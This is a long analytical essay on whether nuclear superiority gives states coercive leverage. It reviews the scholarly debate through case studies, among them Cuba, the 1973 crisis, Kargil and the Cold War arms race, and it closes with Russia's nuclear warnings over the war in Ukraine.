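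This example fits poorly with Kroenig's theory. Pakistan's threat would be believable because its army was losing, whereas states with superior arsenals usually have strong armies too. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, the most believable nuclear threats will often come from states without nuclear superiority.

### How many nuclear threats have there been?

Downes and Glaser define a nuclear compellent threat as a demand that an adversary change the status quo, combined with a threat to use a nuclear weapon if it refuses. The threat may be a statement, or an action such as putting nuclear forces on alert. In the draft they found only ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases:

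| Year | Threat | Demand | Type | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1962 | United States to Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
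| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Selection | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Selection | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States to Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Withdraw a request for US and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting militants and hand over twenty suspects | Selection | No |

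The list is short because most confrontations involving nuclear powers do not meet the definition. In some, such as the 1991 Gulf War, the nuclear power made demands but no nuclear threat. In others, including the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, the nuclear power was trying to prevent an action. Downes and Glaser also leave out signals aimed at an ally, such as Israel's in 1973, which may have been meant to get American help. By their definition, only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset were nuclear threats, and about 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases included one.

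The statistical studies therefore mostly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, or large arsenals with small ones. They contain little evidence about what happens when a government threatens to use the weapons. Kroenig can reply that nuclear weapons may affect a crisis even if nobody mentions them, but then he needs other evidence of their effect, and there is very little in a case like the Congo in 1964.

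Three of the ten threats succeeded, but a few judgements could change that rate considerably. The American message to Egypt, which Downes and Glaser call a borderline case, merely asked President Anwar Sadat to consider what would happen if two nuclear powers confronted each other on Egyptian soil. Without it and Nixon's muddled alert, the rate would be three in eight. If Cuba were counted as a draw rather than a success, the rate would be two in ten. Downes and Glaser say they are more interested in when threats work than in how often.

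They also doubt that they have missed many cases in which a state gave way before anyone threatened it, because a government can usually wait for the threat and still concede in time, and because historians would notice a large concession. This is a good argument about large concessions, but it is less convincing about a government that quietly drops a demand it had planned to make, since that would leave little evidence.

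### Does surprise make the balance matter more?

Downes and Glaser divide the threats by whether the target had anticipated the danger. Suppose B seizes an island from A, knowing that A has ten times as many warheads. B has already taken A's arsenal into account, so reminding B of it is unlikely to make B leave. They call this the selection pathway, and they expect the result to depend on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares.

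Suppose B thought that A had no nuclear weapons, or that A would never bring them into a dispute over an island. A nuclear threat would then force B to consider something it had left out of its original decision. A large nuclear advantage should help A when its threat surprises B in this way.

The American threat to Japan is their clearest example, because Japan's leaders did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until it destroyed Hiroshima. Most of the cabinet then expected more atomic attacks. But the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria three days after the bombing, and historians still argue about which event did more to bring about the surrender. Japan also had no nuclear weapons, so even a clear success would not settle whether superiority helps against a rival that can retaliate with them.

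The Suez threat was a surprise too, but it does not contradict the argument, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear advantage to use. It hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France that it could not yet carry out. The British government was not very worried, and most scholars attribute the withdrawal to American economic pressure.

That leaves Cuba as the only case in the list where a nuclear-armed target faced a surprise threat from a much stronger nuclear power and gave way. By their own account, even that case combined surprise with signalling during the crisis. The surprise pathway is plausible, but only one disputed case supports the claim that it gives leverage over another nuclear power.

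The case histories offer little more evidence for the selection pathway. Downes and Glaser say that only one case follows the full path of repeated escalation. Other cases at least fit their expectation that signals matter. In the winter of 2001–02, after a terrorist attack on its parliament, India sent 800,000 troops to the Pakistani border and test-fired a nuclear-capable missile. The troops then waited for months, and Indian officials said they would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Pakistan made superficial concessions and soon went back on them. If India had made stronger threats, it might have obtained more, but it might also have started a war.

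### Can one crisis support both theories?

Kroenig's book has four case studies: Cuba, the Soviet conflict with China, the 1973 Middle East war and the 1999 fighting at Kargil in Kashmir. Preble and Ruiz re-examined all four and reached the opposite conclusion about each.

On Cuba, Kroenig quotes C. Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's treasury secretary, who said of American nuclear superiority, "That's what made the Russians back off." Preble and Ruiz quote Kennedy, who asked early in the crisis what difference the Cuban missiles made when the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which Dillon did not know. In the discussion by Trager and colleagues, Kyle Beardsley points out that one could even treat the Soviet Union as the challenger, since it got the missiles in Turkey removed and a promise that the United States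 would not invade Cuba. Downes and Glaser count the crisis as a partial American success, but think Khrushchev gave way because he expected an invasion of Cuba that would lead to nuclear war. That fear is consistent with both theories. Kennedy's remark is good evidence that superiority did not make him feel safe, but we can't tell from it whether Khrushchev, who was being asked to remove the missiles, would have held out longer with a stronger arsenal.

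The 1973 crisis is potentially more useful because the superpowers were closer to mutual vulnerability by then. In his review for Goldgeier and colleagues, Glaser says they reached it between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, after the Berlin and Cuban crises. He would also exclude later episodes such as the 1975 war in Angola, where the danger of nuclear war was too remote to affect decisions. These exclusions leave little of the American-Soviet record for testing the points on which the two theories disagree.

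In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which recovered and surrounded Egypt's Third Army. Sadat asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops together. American officials feared that the Soviets would go in alone, and put US forces on higher alert. The Soviet Union stayed out. Kroenig credits the United States with deterring Soviet intervention, and notes that the Americans had nearly twice as many warheads and more accurate missiles.

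Preble and Ruiz reply that the nuclear balance had nothing to do with the Soviet decision to stay out of Egypt. Soviet leaders had ordinary military and diplomatic reasons to avoid fighting the United States there. Part of the alarm in Washington came from a CIA report, later judged mistaken, that Soviet nuclear weapons were on their way to Egypt. They also argue that the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, did not cover Egypt. This argument is weak, since the doctrine did not prevent the Soviet Union from sending troops elsewhere. Their main point is much stronger. The Soviets stayed out, as the United States wanted, but one would expect the same result if they had never much wanted to go in.

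Kroenig also counts Israel's agreement to a ceasefire as an American success. An advantage in warheads over the Soviet Union is a strange explanation for this, because the United States was supplying Israel's army and could pressure Israel without any nuclear threat.

The same war provides contradictory evidence about whether Israel's own nuclear weapons restrained Egypt. Sadat suspected that Israel had them and attacked anyway. But he reportedly told an Israeli minister afterwards that Egyptian troops had stopped short of the Sinai passes because of them. This remark is the only direct evidence that the weapons limited the advance, and Sadat may have wanted to explain why his army had not gone further.

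At Kargil, Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied positions on the Indian side. India drove some of them back, and Pakistan withdrew the rest after its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to look for a way to end the conflict. Kroenig considers this consistent with his theory because India probably had material for more warheads than Pakistan and got what it wanted.

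Pegahi finds little sign that the nuclear balance influenced either government. The Pakistani generals who planned the operation seem to have thought very little about nuclear weapons, and expected to hold their positions until winter froze the front. Sharif knew little about the plan and was worried about his own safety. She thinks the main puzzle on the Indian side is why the government was so restrained. It forbade its forces to cross the Line of Control, beyond which they could have bombed Pakistani supplies, and it did not open another front, although it had done so in 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons.

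A supporter of Kroenig can therefore emphasise that Pakistan withdrew, and a supporter of the nuclear revolution theory can emphasise how cautiously India, the stronger side, fought. Neither fact is enough to show which theory is right. Pakistan was losing the ground war and nearly every foreign government condemned it, which is enough to explain the withdrawal. India's army chief, Ved Prakash Malik, gave tactical and diplomatic reasons for India's restraint. He supposed that ministers must also have had nuclear weapons in mind, but wrote that nobody mentioned them in the meetings.

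Preble and Ruiz add that neither government reliably knew which had the stronger arsenal. If they are right, the actual balance could hardly have decided the outcome, although a mistaken belief about it could have.

### What kind of document would decide between them?

Kroenig looks for "superiority talk", his term for remarks that suggest leaders paid attention to the nuclear balance. Rachel Elizabeth Whitlark, a political scientist who also reviewed his book for Goldgeier and colleagues, objects that such remarks may be propaganda. She adds that much of his evidence shows only that leaders took risks. To support his theory, it would have to show that they took those risks because they had superiority and would not have taken them without it. She acknowledges that historians may never find such evidence.

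Kroenig's treatment of witnesses is another weakness. In 1982 six former officials of the Kennedy administration wrote in *Time* that nuclear superiority had not driven their decisions. Kroenig discounts this because they were Democrats arguing against President Reagan's military build-up. Preble and Ruiz point out that he is not equally suspicious of Dillon, a Republican. Kroenig also relies on statements about Kargil by two former Indian officials, which nobody can check because many of the records are still secret.

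Kroenig also suggests that leaders who deny that the nuclear balance matters were at least thinking about it, and that it would be worse for his theory if nobody had raised the subject. This test is very easy to pass, because both agreement and denial count as signs of attention. Pegahi replies that, by Malik's account, nobody raised the balance at the Indian meetings, which is the outcome Kroenig said would be damaging.

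Preble and Ruiz also object more generally that each crisis happened once, under conditions that will not recur, so nobody can derive a law of nuclear coercion from a handful of them. But they then conclude that superior powers could frighten their adversaries but not compel them. A few unusual crises cannot support a general rule that superiority fails any more than a rule that it works. Their reading of the documents is more persuasive as a reply to Kroenig's examples than as proof of their own conclusion.

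The most useful document would be a record from the time of why one side backed down. Suppose historians found minutes of a Soviet meeting in October 1973 where someone proposed sending paratroopers to Egypt. If Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, refused because a war would hurt the Soviet Union much more than the United States, the minutes would support Kroenig's theory. If he said that a war would destroy both countries and that Egypt was not worth the risk, they would support the nuclear revolution theory. If he worried only that the Israeli air force would shoot down the transport planes, they would support neither theory.

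Even a clear statement of this kind might be an excuse for a decision Brezhnev had already made for other reasons. Better evidence would come from a leader who learned during a crisis that he had misjudged the balance. If he had been ready to stand firm but gave way after his advisers told him that far fewer of his missiles would survive an attack than he had believed, it would be hard to deny that the balance mattered to him.

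## If superiority is useless, why did the superpowers compete for it?

Governments leave far more records about the weapons they bought than about why they backed down in a crisis. By the early 1970s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, both could then have stopped competing. Instead, the United States spent the next two decades making its missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, tracking Soviet missile submarines and planning how to fight a long nuclear war. The Soviet Union built thousands more warheads and large new missiles.

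Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, calls this competition a "massive anomaly" for the theory. He finds the arms control of the period just as puzzling. If extra weapons gained them nothing, the two governments should have found it easy to agree on limits. But apart from a 1972 treaty restricting missile defences, a decade of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced little more than very high ceilings on weapon numbers.

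The arms race gives some support to Kroenig if leaders bought these weapons because they expected to win disputes with them. It is no evidence that superiority gives leverage if leaders bought them because they feared losing their own ability to retaliate, or because they gave in to their generals.

### Was the second strike ever secure?

Green argues that the superpowers competed because mutual vulnerability was delicate. A force that was safe one year might be exposed the next, so a government had to keep improving its weapons just to keep its force safe. It could also hope to make its rival doubt that enough of the rival's forces would survive an attack.

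Accuracy was the main American advantage. Suppose a warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. If engineers halve its typical miss distance, the chance rises to about 94 per cent, the same improvement as making the warhead eight times as powerful. If one such warhead reached each of 1,000 silos, about 500 missiles would survive before the improvement and about 60 after it. A 1972 analysis for the National Security Council similarly found that improved American missiles might leave only 35 Soviet land-based missiles, according to *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Green's book.

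Submarines may have done less than expected to make such calculations irrelevant. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Green argue that American intelligence was much better at finding submarines and mobile missiles than most experts believed. In March 1978, according to the Submarine Force Museum, Norwegian intelligence and American satellites gave warning that a Soviet missile submarine would probably leave port. Underwater listening equipment detected it as it rounded the North Cape. The American submarine *Batfish*, which had come from Virginia towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted it in the Norwegian Sea and trailed it.

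A former senior intelligence official told Long and Green that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal". This claim rests on one unnamed person's recollection, and the United States never attempted such an attack. In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to how often they write "likely", "could have" and "suggestive". In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) agrees that American attack submarines were vastly superior to Soviet missile submarines. He notes that the US Navy, in its 1986 Maritime Strategy, openly planned to attack the Soviet submarines in the protected waters near their coast.

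Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reach a similar conclusion about the Cold War in their 2020 book. *Just Like Yesterday?* explains that they also think a small arsenal is especially dangerous to its owner. The Soviet Union's small arsenal in the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but if war had broken out, the United States would have had a strong reason to destroy it at once. A government in that position would want a larger arsenal even if it never expected to coerce anyone.

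Glaser, who helped develop the theory of the nuclear revolution, concedes in his review for Talmadge and colleagues that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than outside analysts knew, and that Soviet leaders had some reason to doubt their future ability to retaliate. But the submarines were most exposed while Soviet silos were still safe. By the time the silos were becoming vulnerable, the Soviet Union had quieter submarines and was starting to deploy mobile missiles. Green himself says that nuclear stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War. The United States therefore never had a disarming advantage, though Soviet leaders may have worried that it would gain one.

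There is good evidence that Soviet officials had this worry. In a 2017 article on Soviet reactions, Green and Long argue that American advances led Soviet officials to doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that American missile deployments convinced the Soviet high command that the missile fields were "first-strike weapons". The defence ministry adviser who thought Soviet missiles could not hit enough targets for retaliation had a similar concern. Moscow also spent heavily on remedies, including the mobile missiles and a backup system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

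It is less clear how frightened the top leaders were. Many scholars believe that a NATO exercise in November 1983, Able Archer 83, made Soviet leaders fear an imminent first strike. Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Military planners can worry about whether their missiles will survive an attack in ten years' time even if their government doesn't expect one soon.

The Soviet reactions show that American counterforce weapons made the Soviet Union spend money, which benefited the United States. Marc Trachtenberg, another of the reviewers, thinks this helped turn the later Cold War into an economic contest, which the richer side was likely to win. But the reactions don't show coercive leverage either, since nobody has pointed to a dispute in which Soviet leaders gave way because they doubted their submarines. Glaser argues that doubts about a future arsenal should not affect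 whether to start a crisis today, and that even a modest ability to limit damage would have given the United States only a small bargaining advantage.

### Did the generals choose the arms race?

Jervis blamed the competition on pre-nuclear habits of thought, and supporters of his theory also pointed to domestic politics. They argued that the armed forces wanted missions, manufacturers wanted contracts and hawkish politicians wanted a tough policy, and that together they pushed presidents into buying weapons the country didn't need.

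Green tested the domestic explanation against about 20,000 pages of documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. He found relatively little evidence that officers had forced counterforce weapons on civilians, who usually wanted them. When Carter's administration took office in 1977, it was sympathetic to the idea that mutual vulnerability was enough, but within about a year it strongly favoured counterforce.

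Green also explains why the same governments signed arms control agreements. The Soviet Union was good at building large numbers of weapons and the United States at building advanced ones, so a limit on numbers that did not restrict accuracy suited Washington. In the 1970s Schlesinger, as defence secretary, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made agreements harder to verify. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) similarly argues that the United States used the language of stability to tip the balance in its favour during the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks of the 1980s and early 1990s.

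Glaser accepts that the military's influence does not explain everything, but thinks Green underestimates it. The Senate had to approve treaties, and presidents believed it would not do so without the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One choice in the first SALT negotiations was whether to ban MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A ban would have made both sides' silos much safer. Henry Kissinger reportedly decided against seeking one because the Pentagon opposed it, judging the question by "what the traffic would bear".

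Kroenig's simpler explanation is that American leaders wanted superiority because they understood, better than the theorists, that it would help them in a crisis. Green's documents offer some support for this. Kissinger argued that the ability to destroy silos would make American nuclear threats more credible.

But the documents contain surprisingly little about how this would work. Fiona Cunningham, a scholar of nuclear strategy, notes in her review that American leaders did not explain why the Soviets would back down if they could still destroy a handful of American cities. Glaser adds that officials rarely discussed how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack, or how the Soviet Union might protect them during the decade it took to build a new American missile. American officials also denounced Soviet counterforce weapons as a sign of aggressive intentions while the United States led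 the competition in counterforce. This sounds more like the habit Jervis described than a considered theory of leverage.

Green's argument is also narrower than Kroenig's. Green argues that competing in peacetime can be rational, but, as Cunningham points out, he does not challenge the claim that the nuclear balance has no effect on who wins a crisis between mutually vulnerable states. His book is therefore a serious problem for the nuclear revolution theory's prediction about arms races, but it gives much less help to the superiority-brinkmanship synthesis.

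### What was essential equivalence?

American officials also competed because they thought other people might believe an advantage would matter in a war, whether or not the officials believed it themselves.

The SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. At Senator Henry Jackson's urging, Congress asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1974 Schlesinger adopted "essential equivalence" as the official standard, under which Soviet forces should neither be superior nor appear so. He wanted Americans, the Soviets and other countries to see the two sides as equal.

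Harold Brown kept the policy as Carter's defence secretary and defined it more fully in his annual report for the 1979 fiscal year. It had four conditions:

- The Soviet Union should not be able to use its nuclear forces for political leverage, coercion or military advantage.
- The nuclear balance should remain stable, especially in a crisis.
- American advantages should offset any Soviet ones.
- American forces should not be inferior, and nobody should see them as inferior.

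The last condition is that other governments believe superiority matters, because that belief can hurt the side with fewer missiles even if it is wrong. Suppose the Soviet Union has 600 more missiles than the United States, and every expert in Washington agrees that the extra missiles would make no difference in a war. Soviet leaders who think otherwise may press harder over West Berlin, and West German leaders who think otherwise may decide that the Americans will no longer protect them and seek better terms with Moscow.

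This is an argument against inferiority, and it does not imply that the United States would gain anything from being ahead. But the policy gave officials a reason to match almost any Soviet advantage, since they could never be certain which ones foreign governments would notice.

### Nitze's warning

The most influential warning of Soviet superiority came from Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreements. In "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, he argued that the Soviet Union was seeking a theoretical ability to win a nuclear war. He worried less that it would start such a war than that it would use this ability to get its way in a crisis.

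Nitze's reasoning depended on what would be left after the first exchange. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and had more throw-weight, so they could carry more warheads. If they destroyed most American silos, the United States would still have its submarines, but submarine missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy hardened Soviet silos. An American president could either give in or attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviet Union had plenty of missiles left to destroy American cities. Nitze also thought that Soviet civil defence might greatly reduce Soviet deaths. Since both governments could foresee this, the Soviet Union would have the stronger bargaining position without firing a missile. This is very close to Kroenig's theory, with the Soviet Union as the superior side.

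Jan Lodal, a former official on Kissinger's staff, replied in the same journal that the United States would have more than enough surviving weapons to destroy the Soviet Union, whatever the ratio of throw-weight. John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin, writing in *International Security* that summer, questioned whether the attack was feasible. More than a thousand warheads would have to arrive in a carefully timed sequence, and the first explosions might destroy the warheads that followed. Nobody had rehearsed such an attack under realistic conditions, so a Soviet leader would have to risk his country's survival on untested calculations.

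Lodal's reply is a strong argument against the idea that the Soviet Union could win a war, but a less complete answer to Nitze's claim about bargaining, because a Soviet government that believed in its advantage might have taken more risks even if the belief was wrong. Soviet leaders' beliefs therefore mattered a great deal, and American observers often assumed the worst. *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*, a 1980 Christian Science Monitor article, concluded from Soviet doctrine and weapons that the Soviet military had never accepted that nuclear war was unthinkable.

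Later evidence weakened this view. According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 Soviet defence ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and the high command wanted to avoid nuclear war at "all costs". *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet records to re-examine the missile programme that had caused so much alarm. It concludes that the programme did not give the Soviet Union an effective ability to destroy American silos.

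The Soviet Union did become more active abroad in the late 1970s, as Nitze's supporters had feared. But the Monitor article also notes that the Soviets had just acquired the ships and aircraft to send conventional forces to Africa and other distant places. These new ships and aircraft explain the timing at least as well as the nuclear balance does.

### The same arsenals, judged differently

Nitze's critics could dispute who was ahead partly because each side led by some measures. In the mid-1970s the position was roughly this:

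| Measure | Side ahead |
|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | Soviet Union |
| Warheads on long-range missiles and bombers | United States |
| Missile accuracy | United States |
| Long-range bombers | United States |
| Quietness of submarines | United States |

An official who wanted more money for missiles could cite the top two rows, and one who wanted to reassure an ally could cite the others. Logan examined archives and interviews from both countries and found that leaders judged the balance in "inconsistent, asymmetric, and subjective ways", so the two governments were not simply reacting to a shared measure of it.

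History explains some of the difference. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how American planners feared a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack from a great distance. Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and initially worried more about a rearmed Germany with nuclear weapons close to their border. American planners might therefore have considered a missile in West Germany a minor addition to the nuclear balance, and Soviet leaders a major one.

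Logan's findings are a problem for the statistical studies of crises, which mostly count warheads. A count omits accuracy, the ability to find submarines, and what leaders believed. Suppose state A has 3,000 warheads and state B has 2,000, but B's larger missiles alarm A's leaders while A's accuracy alarms B's. Both governments think they are behind, and both are cautious. Such a study would record A as superior, and if A failed to win, the case would count against Kroenig's theory even though A's leaders never thought they were ahead.

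This objection weakens the evidence on both sides. Kroenig can't use it to defend his theory while relying on a correlation between warhead counts and victory. It also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any outcome will fit if a researcher can decide afterwards which side felt stronger.

### Does superiority matter if people believe it does?

For *Minds at war*, Kull (1988), a psychotherapist, interviewed 84 nuclear policy experts to find out why they defended weapons that seemed to him to make no sense. They included former defence secretaries, members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Pentagon officials and analysts. The New York Review of Books (1989) reports that many, perhaps most, accepted that numbers of weapons were not decisive, but still wanted to keep up with the Soviet Union because allies, voters, Soviet leaders or governments in poorer countries might think the numbers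 mattered.

A former member of the Joint Chiefs said he was not really concerned about the military side of the balance, because any exchange would be catastrophic for the Soviets whoever fired first. But he thought people in the third world "just count" missiles and submarines. Another respondent agreed that neither side could win a nuclear war, but still wanted weapons that made the United States look as if it expected to win, because he thought the Soviets believed they could win. When Kull asked how he knew that the Soviets weren't also pretending, he laughed and admitted that he didn't.

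Kull chose people known for supporting new weapons, so his interviews cannot show how common these views were across the government. But the interviews are good evidence that an official could favour superiority without believing in its military value. Buying counterforce missiles is therefore weak evidence that the buyers accepted anything like Kroenig's theory.

The officials' argument could still be right if the leaders making the decisions believe that superiority matters. Suppose states A and B will each accept a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. A buys weapons that would not reduce its losses, but B thinks they would and estimates that A will now accept a 3.9 per cent risk. B may then give way early, so A gains leverage from B's mistake. But if A's own leaders know that the weapons would not protect them, they will still stop at 2 per cent. Their advantage therefore works like a bluff,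 and it fails if B does not give way.

Impressing A's voters or a distant neutral government makes no difference to this contest. Allies matter in a different way, because a frightened ally might change sides or build its own bomb. In his reply to the reviewers, Green says reassuring allies was an especially powerful American motive, but he found only some direct evidence from the 1970s that officials connected it to the strategic balance. European governments were often more worried about nuclear forces in Europe, which more accurate missiles in North Dakota would not have changed.

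Leaders may also give the nuclear balance less weight once nuclear war seems possible. Preble and Ruiz point out that Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, and Reagan made Soviet superiority an issue in 1980. In office, Kennedy warned against forcing a nuclear adversary to choose between humiliation and war, and Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". These were public speeches, and presidents have reason to sound careful. But a president who treated a missile gap as decisive in a crisis could get the country destroyed, a risk that candidates don't face when they campaign on one. Peacetime discussions of the balance are therefore a poor guide to how much it would count in a confrontation.

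Officials also helped to create the perceptions they cited. To get money for a new weapon, they told Congress that the Soviet Union was ahead, and European leaders heard them. The New York Review of Books argues that officials could have corrected these perceptions by changing what they said. In the early 1980s many experts warned of a "window of vulnerability", when Soviet missiles could destroy American silos. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft declared, in effect, that there was no such window, and the alarm faded. The review overstates the case, since the same commission recommended deploying the new MX missile and the United States later deployed 50 of them. Still, putting 50 missiles in existing silos did not make those silos any safer, so the alarm probably faded mostly because officials changed what they said.

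James Lebovic extends this criticism to American policy since the Cold War in *The False Promise of Superiority* (2023). He argues that policymakers focus on what a rival could do with its weapons, because they can measure that, and neglect its intentions. Someone who counts missiles will see a threat in every Soviet advantage, even if no Soviet leader would start a nuclear war over the issues in dispute. In *Roundtable Review 16-33* (Shimko, Avey and colleagues, 2025), Paul Avey credits Lebovic with exposing an inconsistency among supporters of superiority, who say that it gives the United States great advantages but are alarmed by the prospect of a small Iranian arsenal.

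Lebovic also doubts that a government can send a clear message with its weapons, since their effect depends on how the other side interprets them. A government can't show its strength to allies without its adversaries seeing it too. During the Cold War, missiles meant to assure allies that the United States was not falling behind looked to Soviet generals like preparations for a first strike.

Avey finds a tension in Lebovic's argument. It is hard to see why nuclear weapons deter so well if governments rarely expect anyone to use them. But if even a slight chance of their use is frightening, it is hard to see why states without them sometimes attack states that have them. Lebovic's argument is more convincing as a case against the political value of extra weapons than as a full account of how deterrence works.

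Mark Bell, another reviewer, raises the more practical objection that if policymakers everywhere tend to overrate superiority, a government that ignores the nuclear balance may face rivals who do not. Both sides might be better off if they stopped competing, but neither may want to stop alone. This is a reason to take a rival's beliefs seriously, but doing so requires evidence of what the rival believes. American officials had very little such evidence in the 1970s, and the interviews with Soviet officials suggest that the Americans often guessed wrong.

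## What have Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine shown?

Since invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia has used nuclear warnings to try to limit how other countries respond. Western officials have again had to guess how leaders in Moscow think about nuclear war. Because Russia has made several different demands, the case helps to show what such warnings can and can't achieve.

### The main signals and the responses

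Five days before the invasion, President Vladimir Putin attended an exercise of Russia's strategic nuclear forces, and European media widely showed video of it. As the invasion began, he warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never experienced. He also ordered a "special regime of combat duty". *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Stein, 2023) reports that this alert only put more staff in command centres and that Russia took no nuclear weapons out of storage. President Biden promised to support Ukraine but said American forces would not fight Russia unless it attacked the United States or its allies. France sent two extra missile submarines to sea in March. According to *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026), it didn't announce the move but expected Russia to notice.

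Alarm peaked that autumn, when Ukraine was driving Russian forces back around Kharkiv and Kherson. On 21 September Putin said Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" to defend its territory, adding "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson. American intelligence agencies told Biden that the chance of Russian nuclear use could be as high as 50 per cent if Russian lines collapsed and Russia was at risk of losing Crimea. On 27 October Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In November the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

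In 2023 Russia moved some shorter-range nuclear weapons to Belarus but kept control of them. In September 2024 Putin warned that NATO would be at war with Russia if it let Ukraine fire long-range Western missiles at Russian territory. The United States allowed this in November. Within days Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine, under which Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both. Russia also fired the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro without a nuclear warhead. The Biden administration did not withdraw its permission.

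Kofman (2026) reports in *Running to Stand Still* that Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in 2025 and put nine heavy bombers out of service. The bombers were part of Russia's strategic nuclear forces. On Stein's reading of Russian doctrine, any attack on those forces would count as a threat to the state's existence, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

In late September 2026 Russia accused NATO of planning to blockade Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and said it would be ready to use nuclear weapons to defend it. Putin endorsed the warning on 1 October, according to ABC News' *Putin warns of using 'all weapons' in its arsenal* (2026). NATO denied posing any risk to Kaliningrad and told Russia to stop making nuclear threats. In mid-November Putin signed a declaration with the American and Chinese presidents that nuclear war cannot be won and should never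 be fought. About a week later Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia would consider a nuclear strike, according to Sanders's *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (2026).

The war is now in its fifth year. At the end of November, Zelensky said Ukraine was ready for a ceasefire along the front line (Meduza, *Zelensky says Ukraine is ready for a ceasefire along the front line*, 2026). In early December, European, Ukrainian and American officials met to prepare for peace talks with Russia (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). But American and European intelligence agencies think Putin wants to keep fighting at least until the end of winter, according to a New York Times report summarised by The New Voice of Ukraine (*Putin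 plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027*, 2026).

### How many of these were serious threats?

Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one, in September and October 2022, was serious. He calls most of the others allusions, which remind people of Russia's nuclear weapons without threatening to use them soon.

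Perkovich judges a statement by four tests:

- whether it comes from a leader who can order a launch
- whether it makes a clear demand
- whether the state's losses meet its own conditions for nuclear use
- whether the leader would have to act soon

He judges an action more dangerous if it is secret, hard to detect and rare, involves the weapons themselves, and looks more like preparation for an attack than protection against one. Secrecy matters because a leader who only wants to frighten an opponent needs the opponent to see what he is doing, while one who plans to attack has good reason to hide it.

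By these tests, the February 2022 alert was a gesture. Medvedev's article fails the first because he cannot order a launch. The Kaliningrad warning is harder to dismiss because Putin endorsed it and it set a clear condition. But NATO had not blockaded Kaliningrad, so Russia had suffered no loss that required immediate action.

The most detailed record of the signals is an index of 452 coded Russian and Western statements from autumn 2021 to January 2025, compiled by the German Institute for International and Security Affairs and the Peace Research Center Prague. In *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, Horovitz and Smetana sort each side's signals into eight types, separating, for example, a conditional threat to use nuclear weapons from a warning that events might get out of control. Peace Research Center Prague's *New working paper* (2025) reports that most Russian signals were warnings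 of uncontrolled escalation. Western governments mostly tried to deter nuclear use, calm the situation and reinforce the norm against it.

Horovitz and Smetana connect the Russian warnings with Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. But Stein points out that such a threat works mainly through what leaders do and how much control they give up. Putin talked about losing control while keeping his warheads in storage, so most of his signals probably did little to change the risk of nuclear war. Western leaders therefore had less reason to give in to this brinkmanship.

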